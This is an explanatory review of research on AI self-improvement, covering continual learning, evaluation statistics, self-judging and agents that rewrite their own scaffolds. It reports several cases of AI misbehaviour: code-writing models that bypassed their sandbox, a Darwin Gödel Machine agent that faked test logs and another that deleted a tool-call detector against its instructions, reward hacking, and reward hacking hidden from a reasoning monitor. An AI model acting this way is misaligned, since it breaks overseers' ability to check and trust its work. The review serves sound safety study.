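Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. Reinforcement learning has no errors to correct, so the divergence stays at zero. Supervised training on examples that all use the second answer might reverse the percentages. The model would be no more accurate, but the divergence would be 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76.

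This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal gave the small network supervised training on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is what matters but report that the link with KL divergence didn't always hold in their experiments.

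They also found that models still forgot a lot when trained on correct answers they had written before training began. Having the models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This may help explain why SEAL has trouble with long sequences, since its inner loop trains on the same notes ten times.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses worked examples instead. One copy of the model sees an example in its prompt. A second copy answers without the example and learns to match the first copy's predictions on those answers. In this way, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones.

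Later studies of a related method, SDPO, reached conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on a coding task with SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that when training continued over new material, SDPO caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, because teacher and student amplified each other's quirks. On-policy data therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee stability when the same model also supplies the corrections.

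### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced forgetting by keeping new facts away from the weights that old ones depend on. They replaced one MLP in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a small number. For each batch of new text, their software scores slot $i$ by

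$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\ln\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts the uses of the slot in the new batch and $b(i)$ is the number of batches, out of a sample $B$ of 1,000 batches of general text, that use it. A slot that every general batch uses gets a score of zero, however often the new text needs it. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, its score on a separate set of questions had fallen by 11% with the memory method, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the memory method used a different optimizer, but it also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. Ordinary models don't have such a memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

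### When a model learns too much from itself

Training successive models on text written by earlier ones can also cause model collapse, in which the output becomes narrower and less accurate. Chance alone can start it. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. If 100 of the 1,000 sentences came from the original source in each generation, a lost fact would return after about ten generations on average.

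STaR discards reasoning that reaches a wrong answer, so most errors don't accumulate, but the correct solutions can still become less varied. Suppose a model uses one method in 80% of its attempts and succeeds 50% of the time, and uses another in the remaining 20% and succeeds 40% of the time. If the model trains only on its successes, the first method's share rises to 83% after one round and 97% after ten, so the second nearly disappears even if some problems can't be solved without it.

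Cheong and colleagues saw this narrowing in the instructions their model wrote. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between instructions from the same round rose from 0.81 to 0.98 when the model could consult its record. Accuracy also fell. With the human instruction to rewrite each passage, it dropped from 50.3% to 40.7% over four rounds, whereas in SEAL it had risen over two rounds.

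One likely reason is that SEAL trains on the original passage as well as the notes, while Cheong and colleagues left the passage out. The passage provides fresh data that doesn't depend on the model's paraphrasing. Cheong and colleagues suspect that their model learned to write shorter, safer rewrites that omitted facts. But they had also switched to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, kept two self-edits per passage instead of one, and used a different grader, so the missing passage may not be the whole explanation.

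### Continual learning outside the laboratory

By late 2026 it was not yet normal for chatbots to learn continually, that is, to keep gaining knowledge and skills after training. Fan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a language model "is trained once, frozen and deployed". A year earlier, Zweiger had told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

Narrower systems are further along. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual learning feature in MVTec's commercial machine-vision software that lets a model adapt when a production line changes. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch data, during which 25 product configurations entered production. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that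 included ordinary fine-tuning. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a research model for robots that adjusts during planning, for example when an object weighs less than expected.

After an update, a factory can retest the model on all 25 of its configurations. A chatbot's operator would find it much harder to tell what an update had erased, because nobody can list everything people use a chatbot for.

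## Studies of how to tell whether a changed model is better

Finding out whether a change has helped can take far more computation than making it. Fan and colleagues evaluated an edited model on 490 problems, with eight answers per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per answer, so the model might have had to generate 64 million tokens. For a model with 27 billion weights, generating that many tokens takes about 35 billion times as many operations as writing a rank-one edit into a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the test would take at least 2.4 hours, about three times as long as training an adapter on 10 million tokens. Even a test of this size can barely detect a gain of one percentage point.

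### How many problems a test needs

A model's score on a sample of problems differs from its true accuracy because of luck. The standard error measures the typical size of the difference. If two models with accuracy close to $p$ each give one answer to $n$ problems, and the two sets of problems are different, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

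A common rule accepts a gain only if it is at least two standard errors, which a useless change would achieve about 2% of the time. To detect a one-point gain by this rule, the standard error must be half a point. At 57% accuracy, that requires

$$n=\frac{2\times0.57\times0.43}{0.005^2}\approx19{,}600$$

problems per model. Even then, a change that truly adds one point would pass only half the time, because its measured gain is as likely to fall below one point as above it. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about twice as many problems.

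Much of this luck comes from the choice of problems, since one model may happen to get an easier set. A paired test removes this source of luck by giving both models the same problems. For each problem $i$, Fan and colleagues take the share of correct answers after the edit, subtract the share before it, and call the result $d_i$. The estimated gain is the average of the $d_i$ over $m$ problems, and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{m}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$.

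If both versions always solve a problem, or both always fail it, its $d_i$ is zero. In the evaluation of the model's first successful edit, the two versions disagreed in 536 of 3,920 pairs of answers, or 13.7%. If they had answered unrelated problems, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs.

The table applies this rate of disagreement to detecting a one-point gain at two standard errors. This assumes that the edit helps equally on every problem and that answers to the same problem are independent.

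| Design | Problems | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different problems, one answer each | 19,600 | 19,600 |
| Different problems, eight answers each | 14,800 | 119,000 |
| Same problems, one answer each | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Same problems, eight answers each | 680 | 5,500 |

Repeating answers is inefficient when the models get different problems, because it doesn't reduce the error that arises when one model happens to get easier problems. In a paired test, repeating answers requires no more answers in total and only an eighth as many problems, which is useful because good problems with reliable answers are scarce. But edits usually help on some problems and hurt on others. If the true effect typically varied by ten points from problem to problem, the test in the last row would need about 1,080 problems instead of 680.

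With 490 problems and eight answers to each, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a gain must reach about 1.2 points to pass. The first edit gained 1.1 points, which was borderline.

The number of answers needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a change worth a tenth of a point needs a hundred times as many answers as one worth a full point. A model could test ten such small changes together, but the result would not show which of them did harm. This is a serious problem for any process that improves a model in many small steps, because the model may be able to write good edits much faster than it can confirm that they are good.

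### Choosing the best of many edits

A model looking for an edit usually tries many, and the one with the highest score is partly the luckiest. Suppose a model tests 20 useless edits, each with a standard error of 1.2 points, and their errors are independent. Each edit has only a 2.3% chance of appearing to gain two standard errors, but the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.977^{20}\approx37\%$$

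On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain 2.2 points. With 100 useless edits, the chance rises to 90% and the apparent gain to 3.0 points.

A stricter threshold can bring the overall chance of a false success among 20 edits back to 2.3%, but each edit must then gain about three standard errors instead of two, which takes more than twice as many answers. Choosing the edit on practice problems and then testing only the best one on held-out problems usually takes less work.

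The winner's score will probably fall in the second test. If the true gains of the candidate edits follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate of an edit's true gain is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\times\text{measured gain}$$

If $\tau$ is 1 point and the standard error is 1.2, an edit with a measured gain of 2.5 points has an expected true gain of only about 1.0. A more precise test brings the expected gain closer to the measured one.

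Held-out problems also become practice problems once a model uses its results on them to decide which edits to keep. Fan and colleagues took 3,000 practice problems and 1,000 held-out ones from the same collection. If each evaluation used 490 new problems, the held-out set would be enough for two evaluations, and a model that edited itself every day would need about 180,000 new problems a year. Reusing the old ones would gradually favour edits that suit those particular problems.

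Testing each edit on new problems still lets some errors through. If a model made 100 useless edits and tested them this way, two or three would pass and stay in the weights.

### Damage that the test does not cover

An edit can improve a model's average score while ruining one of its abilities. If accuracy rises by 2 points on 95% of tasks and falls by 30 points on the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.4 points. A developer who wanted to rule out a one-point loss in each of 100 abilities would need about 5,500 paired answers for each, or 550,000 in all. By chance, about two of the 100 tests would show a false loss. The developer would have to repeat those tests, and abilities missing from the list would still be untested.

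The form of a test's questions also affects which damage it can find. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts but remained much better at recognising them. A true-or-false test would have missed much of the loss.

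In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answers in the training text with new ones. When asked directly, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. With only direct questions, the update would have looked like a complete success. The likely cause is that the new text never said the old answer was wrong, and Davidson and colleagues point out that real updates rarely say this either.

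Training loss did not reveal such differences. When the models were first learning the facts, their loss could fall steadily while they went from recognising a fact to being able to state it. Loss takes little compute to measure, but it can't replace tests of what the model does.

### When a model judges its own answers

Reference answers exist for only a small part of what people want models to do. A model could grade its own work instead, but this helps only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the advantage the generation-verification gap and define it as

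$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is accuracy. The expression $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the answers of $f$ after $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it approves 40 correct ones and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy is therefore 67% among approved answers and 50% among all answers, a gap of 17 points. Fine-tuning on the approved answers can then move the model's accuracy towards 67%. If the model approved correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the filtering would not help, however confident its verdicts were.

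Song and colleagues measured how much models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, before any chat training, gained by judging their own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. On two sets of mathematics problems, almost no method of judging helped the smallest models, although they could solve some of the problems. Among larger models, judging delivered a steadily larger share of the possible improvement as pretraining computation increased, provided that the model reasoned before giving a score.

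The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2 on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Weights | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Judging a trivia answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it, so even the largest model gained almost nothing. Checking a completed sudoku is far easier than solving one, and the largest model nearly tripled its accuracy by checking its own solutions. The smaller models couldn't check the grids reliably and gained nothing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can presumably judge much more. But a model too weak to judge its own work at a task still can't improve at it this way.

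The trivia result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to recognise a fact before they can state it. One probable explanation is that Davidson and colleagues showed the models the correct answer and asked about it, while Song and colleagues had the models judge only their own answers. Being able to recognise the right answer doesn't help a model if that answer never appears among its attempts.

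The benefit may also be limited to facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the answer for the most obscure facts, could only recognise it for better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known. A model that used its own judgement to improve its knowledge would therefore gain nothing on the facts it knew least about.

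Song and colleagues also had models judge one another. The gap grew with the strength of the judge but shrank with the strength of the writer, because a stronger writer's mistakes were harder to spot. A self-improving model's judgement must therefore improve as fast as its answers, which didn't happen in their experiments. When models with 7 to 72 billion weights repeatedly trained on answers they had approved, the gap shrank almost to nothing within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, so fewer problems had a correct solution among many attempts.

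Part of the improvement in the first round came from better formatting rather than better judgement. Two of the models had been losing marks for putting correct answers in the wrong format, and fine-tuning corrected this. The rise in their scores therefore overstated how much they had improved at mathematics.

Combining methods of judging can widen the gap. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2, one method gained 5.3 points and another 2.8, while keeping only the answers that passed both gained 7.7. The limit still arrives, though later, because the same model makes all the judgments.

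### When a model learns to satisfy the measure

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran self-judged training for much longer. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The method relies on the majority usually being right. Suppose a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 attempts will be right about 87% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 87% of the time, and training will then reinforce the mistake.

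At first, this roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On two of three training sets, the model matched one trained with reference answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with reference answers kept improving.

Shafayat and colleagues describe a model that was rewarded for agreeing with itself. It learned to write nearly random text and then give the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, so the reward alone would have suggested a large improvement. To catch this failure, they recommend testing the model on a small set of problems with reference answers and stopping training when accuracy peaks.

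Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar result with a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the penalty accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (main figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

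If those signs reflect the true number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, although it comes from only one pair of runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

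It also shows why published rates of reward hacking should be read with care. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Such a review finds cheating most easily when the model writes about it. Suppose a monitor catches every hack that a model mentions and no others, and reports a rate of 5%. The true rate would be 5.6% if the share of hacks the model didn't mention was the same as at the start of Google's run, and 7.9% if it was the same as at the end. Two models with the same reported rate may therefore cheat at different rates, and a change that lowers the reported rate may only make cheating harder to detect.

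A model that edits weights directly can run into the same problem without using gradients. For instance, if its test rewards finishing before the token limit, an edit that cuts every answer short will score well. Trying more edits makes it more likely that one of them exploits a flaw in the test. Random grading errors are much less dangerous. If a grader mismarks 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true gain of 1 point appears as a gain of 0.9.

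### Measuring the ability to do research

A model meant to improve its successors needs to become better at AI research, which is much harder to score than mathematics. METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

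Measuring how long people take to do the tasks requires a lot of labor. If three people each tried 50 tasks, and each task took 27 hours, they would work 4,050 hours in total, about two years of full-time work for one person. Some tasks are so hard that no one in the test finishes them, so METR has to estimate the time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

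Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A researcher comparing two versions of a model between 3 and 30 minutes could greatly overestimate what a change had achieved.

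The tasks that depend most on judgement have no automatic grader. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A model would need to design evaluations to verify its own improvements without human help, so slow progress on that task matters more than its small place in METR's suite suggests.

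Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told the magazine that he expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that the acceleration it found in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Success on a benchmark can also overstate usefulness at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google give models internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the horizons from another capability index instead of using METR's measurements directly, so some of the difference may come from that step. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's tasks, which are easier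 to check.

Watching the research doesn't settle the matter. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

The value of a research direction may take months to become clear, so nobody can collect thousands of results for each version of a model. If a developer gave each of two versions 50 separate projects and scored each project as a success or a failure, their success rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to reach two standard errors. A change that made a model slightly better or worse at research would go unnoticed.

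### Tasks with an exact checker

Verification is much easier when a program can check an answer exactly. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so one accepted proof is enough to establish a theorem. Likewise, a short program can check a completed sudoku, even for a small model that can't check the grid itself. In these tasks the checking program does not have to be as capable as the model, and it applies the same criteria however the model changes.

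In an experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, a model trained on the majority vote among its own answers stopped improving and then collapsed, but training on the same problems with reference answers kept working. Newsroom America similarly notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the solutions.

The speed of a program is almost as easy to verify. If running times vary by about 2% from one run to the next, 32 runs of each version are enough to detect a 1% speed-up at two standard errors. The new version must also give correct results. A program could pass the tests by storing the answers to the test inputs, but fresh inputs will usually expose that. A model is therefore much less likely to mistake a bad change for an improvement when it edits the software that runs or trains it than when it edits its weights.

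A proof checker removes grading errors and makes new test problems less work to create, because nobody has to prepare a reference proof. But it can't establish whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. It also checks only individual proofs, so finding out whether an edited model proves more theorems than the original still takes a sample of theorems and enough attempts at each, and the table of sample sizes still applies. The checker also doesn't show whether the edit has made the model worse at anything else.

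## Experiments on improving the software around a fixed model

A model can improve its scaffold much more easily than its weights. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a coding agent whose file-editing tool could only overwrite whole files. The agent wrote a replacement that swaps one piece of text for another, but only if the old text occurs exactly once. Any programmer can read this change and see what it does and which other parts of the program use it, but nobody can do that with a change to a weight matrix.

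The change required a few pages of code and no gradient computation. It took effect as soon as the agent saved the file, and restoring the old file would have undone it. The researchers didn't need access to any weights, because the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used through the company's servers. Broken code also tends to be easier to notice than damaged weights, because a program with a syntax error stops, while a network with a damaged weight matrix keeps producing output.

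### From better prompts to programs that rewrite themselves

The prompt is the simplest part of a scaffold to improve. In systems such as OPRO and Promptbreeder, a language model proposes new wordings, and the software keeps those that lead to better results. Other systems keep a growing memory of strategies that worked or failed and show them to the model on later attempts. The record that helped Cheong and colleagues' model choose better training settings was a memory of this kind. In most such systems, people write the program that runs the search, and the model can't change it.

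Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, let a model rewrite that program too. They define an improver as a program $I$ that takes a scoring function $u$, a current solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should score higher. Their starting improver simply asked the model for several better versions and kept the best one. The score of an improver is its average result over a set $D$ of tasks:

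$$\hat u(I)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D}u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Since an improver is itself a piece of code with a score, STOP can give it its own code as the solution to work on:

$$I_t=I_{t-1}(\hat u,\,I_{t-1},\,L)$$

With GPT-4, the improvers' average performance rose over several rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits. GPT-4 proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping the few best solutions and developing each of them further. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12% of runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas, but its code was too simple or wrong.

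The starting code ran candidate programs in a restricted environment, or sandbox. About 42 of the 10,000 improvers that GPT-4 wrote appeared to bypass it. One included the explanation that this was a more efficient way to compute the score. Adding a comment telling the model not to change the sandbox setting did not reduce the rate. In another case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring function gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

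Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) went further in *Gödel Agent* and let an agent change its own code while running. The agent reads its functions from the computer's memory, overwrites them and continues with the new versions. It can rewrite both the part that solves problems and the part that decides what to rewrite. On a set of multilingual mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 28.0% with a prompt to reason step by step and 64.2% with the program the agent had developed. An earlier system, in which a fixed agent designed others, reached 53.4%.

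This freedom carries some risk. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 trials on those problems, and 14 trials ended with a worse program than the original. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed to make further changes. Most trials recovered because the agent could see error messages and return to an earlier version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

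Zhang and colleagues' system replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It also borrows an idea from evolution by keeping an archive of working agents instead of only the latest or the best. The archive starts with one agent, whose only tools are a command line and the crude file editor. Each round has four steps.

The software first picks a parent from the archive. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

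$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no working children gets 0.27, so the weaker but less explored agent is more likely to become a parent. Every agent with an imperfect score has some chance of being selected.

Next, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which creates a child. The software tests the child on ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. It tests the most promising agents on another 140. Children that work join the archive, even if they score lower than their parents. On SWE-bench, about half of the children worked.

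The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in six programming languages. The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best solved 50.0%. The best agent could view and edit parts of files, retry when it had changed no source code, and choose among several attempted solutions. One of its ancestors had scored lower than that ancestor's parent, so a search that kept only improvements would not have followed this line of descent.

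The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the gap between the two final scores is to be expected, because the best of many agents was chosen by its score on those 50 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% is more reliable than either score, because both agents used the same model and so had the same prior exposure to the problems. The range of tasks was also narrow. All 200 came from three projects, and about three quarters came from one, the web framework Django.

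### How much came from self-improvement

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives each version's best score, in percent, on the tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
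| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row is the most informative for a theory of self-improvement. In that version, the agents improved but the agent that modified them did not, yet it still achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining 40% is evidence that better coding agents are also better at modifying agents, though on Polyglot it is only five tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, so its result there was not due to chance.

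The archive mattered more because, without it, a single bad change became the starting point for every later change, and the system made almost no progress.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. A run without self-improvement or without the archive cost $10,000, so the comparison doesn't show what these simpler versions would have achieved with the same budget. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost $350. If about 41 of the 80 children were tested on all 60, those tests alone cost more than $14,000. Writing a change to a scaffold costs little, but measuring its effect can cost as much as measuring the effect of a change to the weights.

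### Agents that gamed their checks

The agents sometimes pretended to use their tools. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one that wrote a fake log of passing unit tests without running any. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent continued as though its code had passed.

The researchers tried to have the system stop its agents from imitating tool calls. Their software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2.0 for avoiding this and using tools properly. One agent reached 1.67 with legitimate measures, such as deleting invented tool results from its output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications. Although its instructions said not to change the markers, it had removed the code that inserted them, so the detector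 could no longer catch imitated calls.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. They caught this case by reading the archive, which records every change. An edit to a few thousand weights that had the same effect would be much harder to recognise.

### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that the score is a poor guide to an agent's ability to improve itself. Its method instead ranks agents by the combined results of their descendants. For example, an agent that solved 5 of 10 tasks, but whose descendants solved 45 of 60, would rank above one that solved 7 of 10 but whose descendants solved 20 of 60.

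Later systems try to get more information from each test. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), groups of agents share what they have learned. They fixed bugs in their own framework in 1.4 attempts on average, compared with five for earlier systems. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of them faulty. An agent that picks a part at random has a one in five chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only two parts with the first, the fault must be in one of those two, so the chance rises to one in two. With the paper's method, the Polyglot score of an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion weights rose from 50.8% to 93.3%.

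Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark tests from the search. In their system, ELITE, a model reads the agent's code, proposes several improvements and builds each one on a separate copy of the agent. It reads all the results and decides which changes work together, which overlap and which conflict. It then writes one new version that combines the compatible changes. The only automatic checks are basic, such as whether the program starts and its tools respond. If the new version fails them, the system keeps the old one.

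On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long, respectively. One task is worth 1.7 points, so the three results are practically equal. When Ren and colleagues removed the basic checks, performance fell sharply.

ELITE depends on the model being able to read code. A model can see that two functions expect different inputs before it runs either of them. It could not see by similar inspection that two edits to a weight matrix interfere with each other, so it would have to test them together.

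### Building tools

A model can also write programs that do part of its work. Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the video game Minecraft, writes short programs for tasks in the game and saves the working ones in a skill library. Later programs can call them, so the model doesn't have to work out the same skill twice. However, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that such a system doesn't rewrite the machinery by which it improves, which in Voyager is the method for adding skills to the library.

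A tool can make the model unnecessary. Yin and colleagues' agent tried six times to improve how a language model solved the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. It then replaced the model with an ordinary search program, which solved every problem. Editing the model's weights is unlikely to match that result on a task with so few possibilities to check.

Some tasks, such as picking out the important lines in a log file, are hard to write as ordinary code. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to turn a written description of such a task into an adapter for a much smaller model. With the adapter, the small model, which has 0.6 billion weights, performed as well as a 32-billion-weight model working from a prompt and used about one fiftieth of the memory. The 4-billion-weight model runs once for each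 new tool, and the tool can then run offline on a laptop. The tool here is itself a set of weights, but the model that produces them learned to do so from 10 million examples.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of programs with their scores, prompts a language model to modify some of them, and tests the results. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, that needs very few tests because it rejects programs too similar to earlier ones. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a network's arithmetic on a chip. Some of these kernels were for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so the system slightly shortened the training of those models' successors.

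The loop exists, but each pass through it gives a limited gain. If a kernel takes up 5% of a training run and becomes 1.25 times as fast, the run gets 1% shorter. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save only 5%. A faster kernel also doesn't change what the model learns, though the developer can use the saved computation for more training.

### Whether the gains transfer

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their best agents with other models and on other tasks. The scores are percentages.

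| Agent developed on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

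The improvements to the agent developed on SWE-bench generalise across models. The researchers conclude the same about the agent developed on Polyglot, but it gained only about three tasks out of 225 with each new model. Its scaffold may mainly have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model it ran on during the search.

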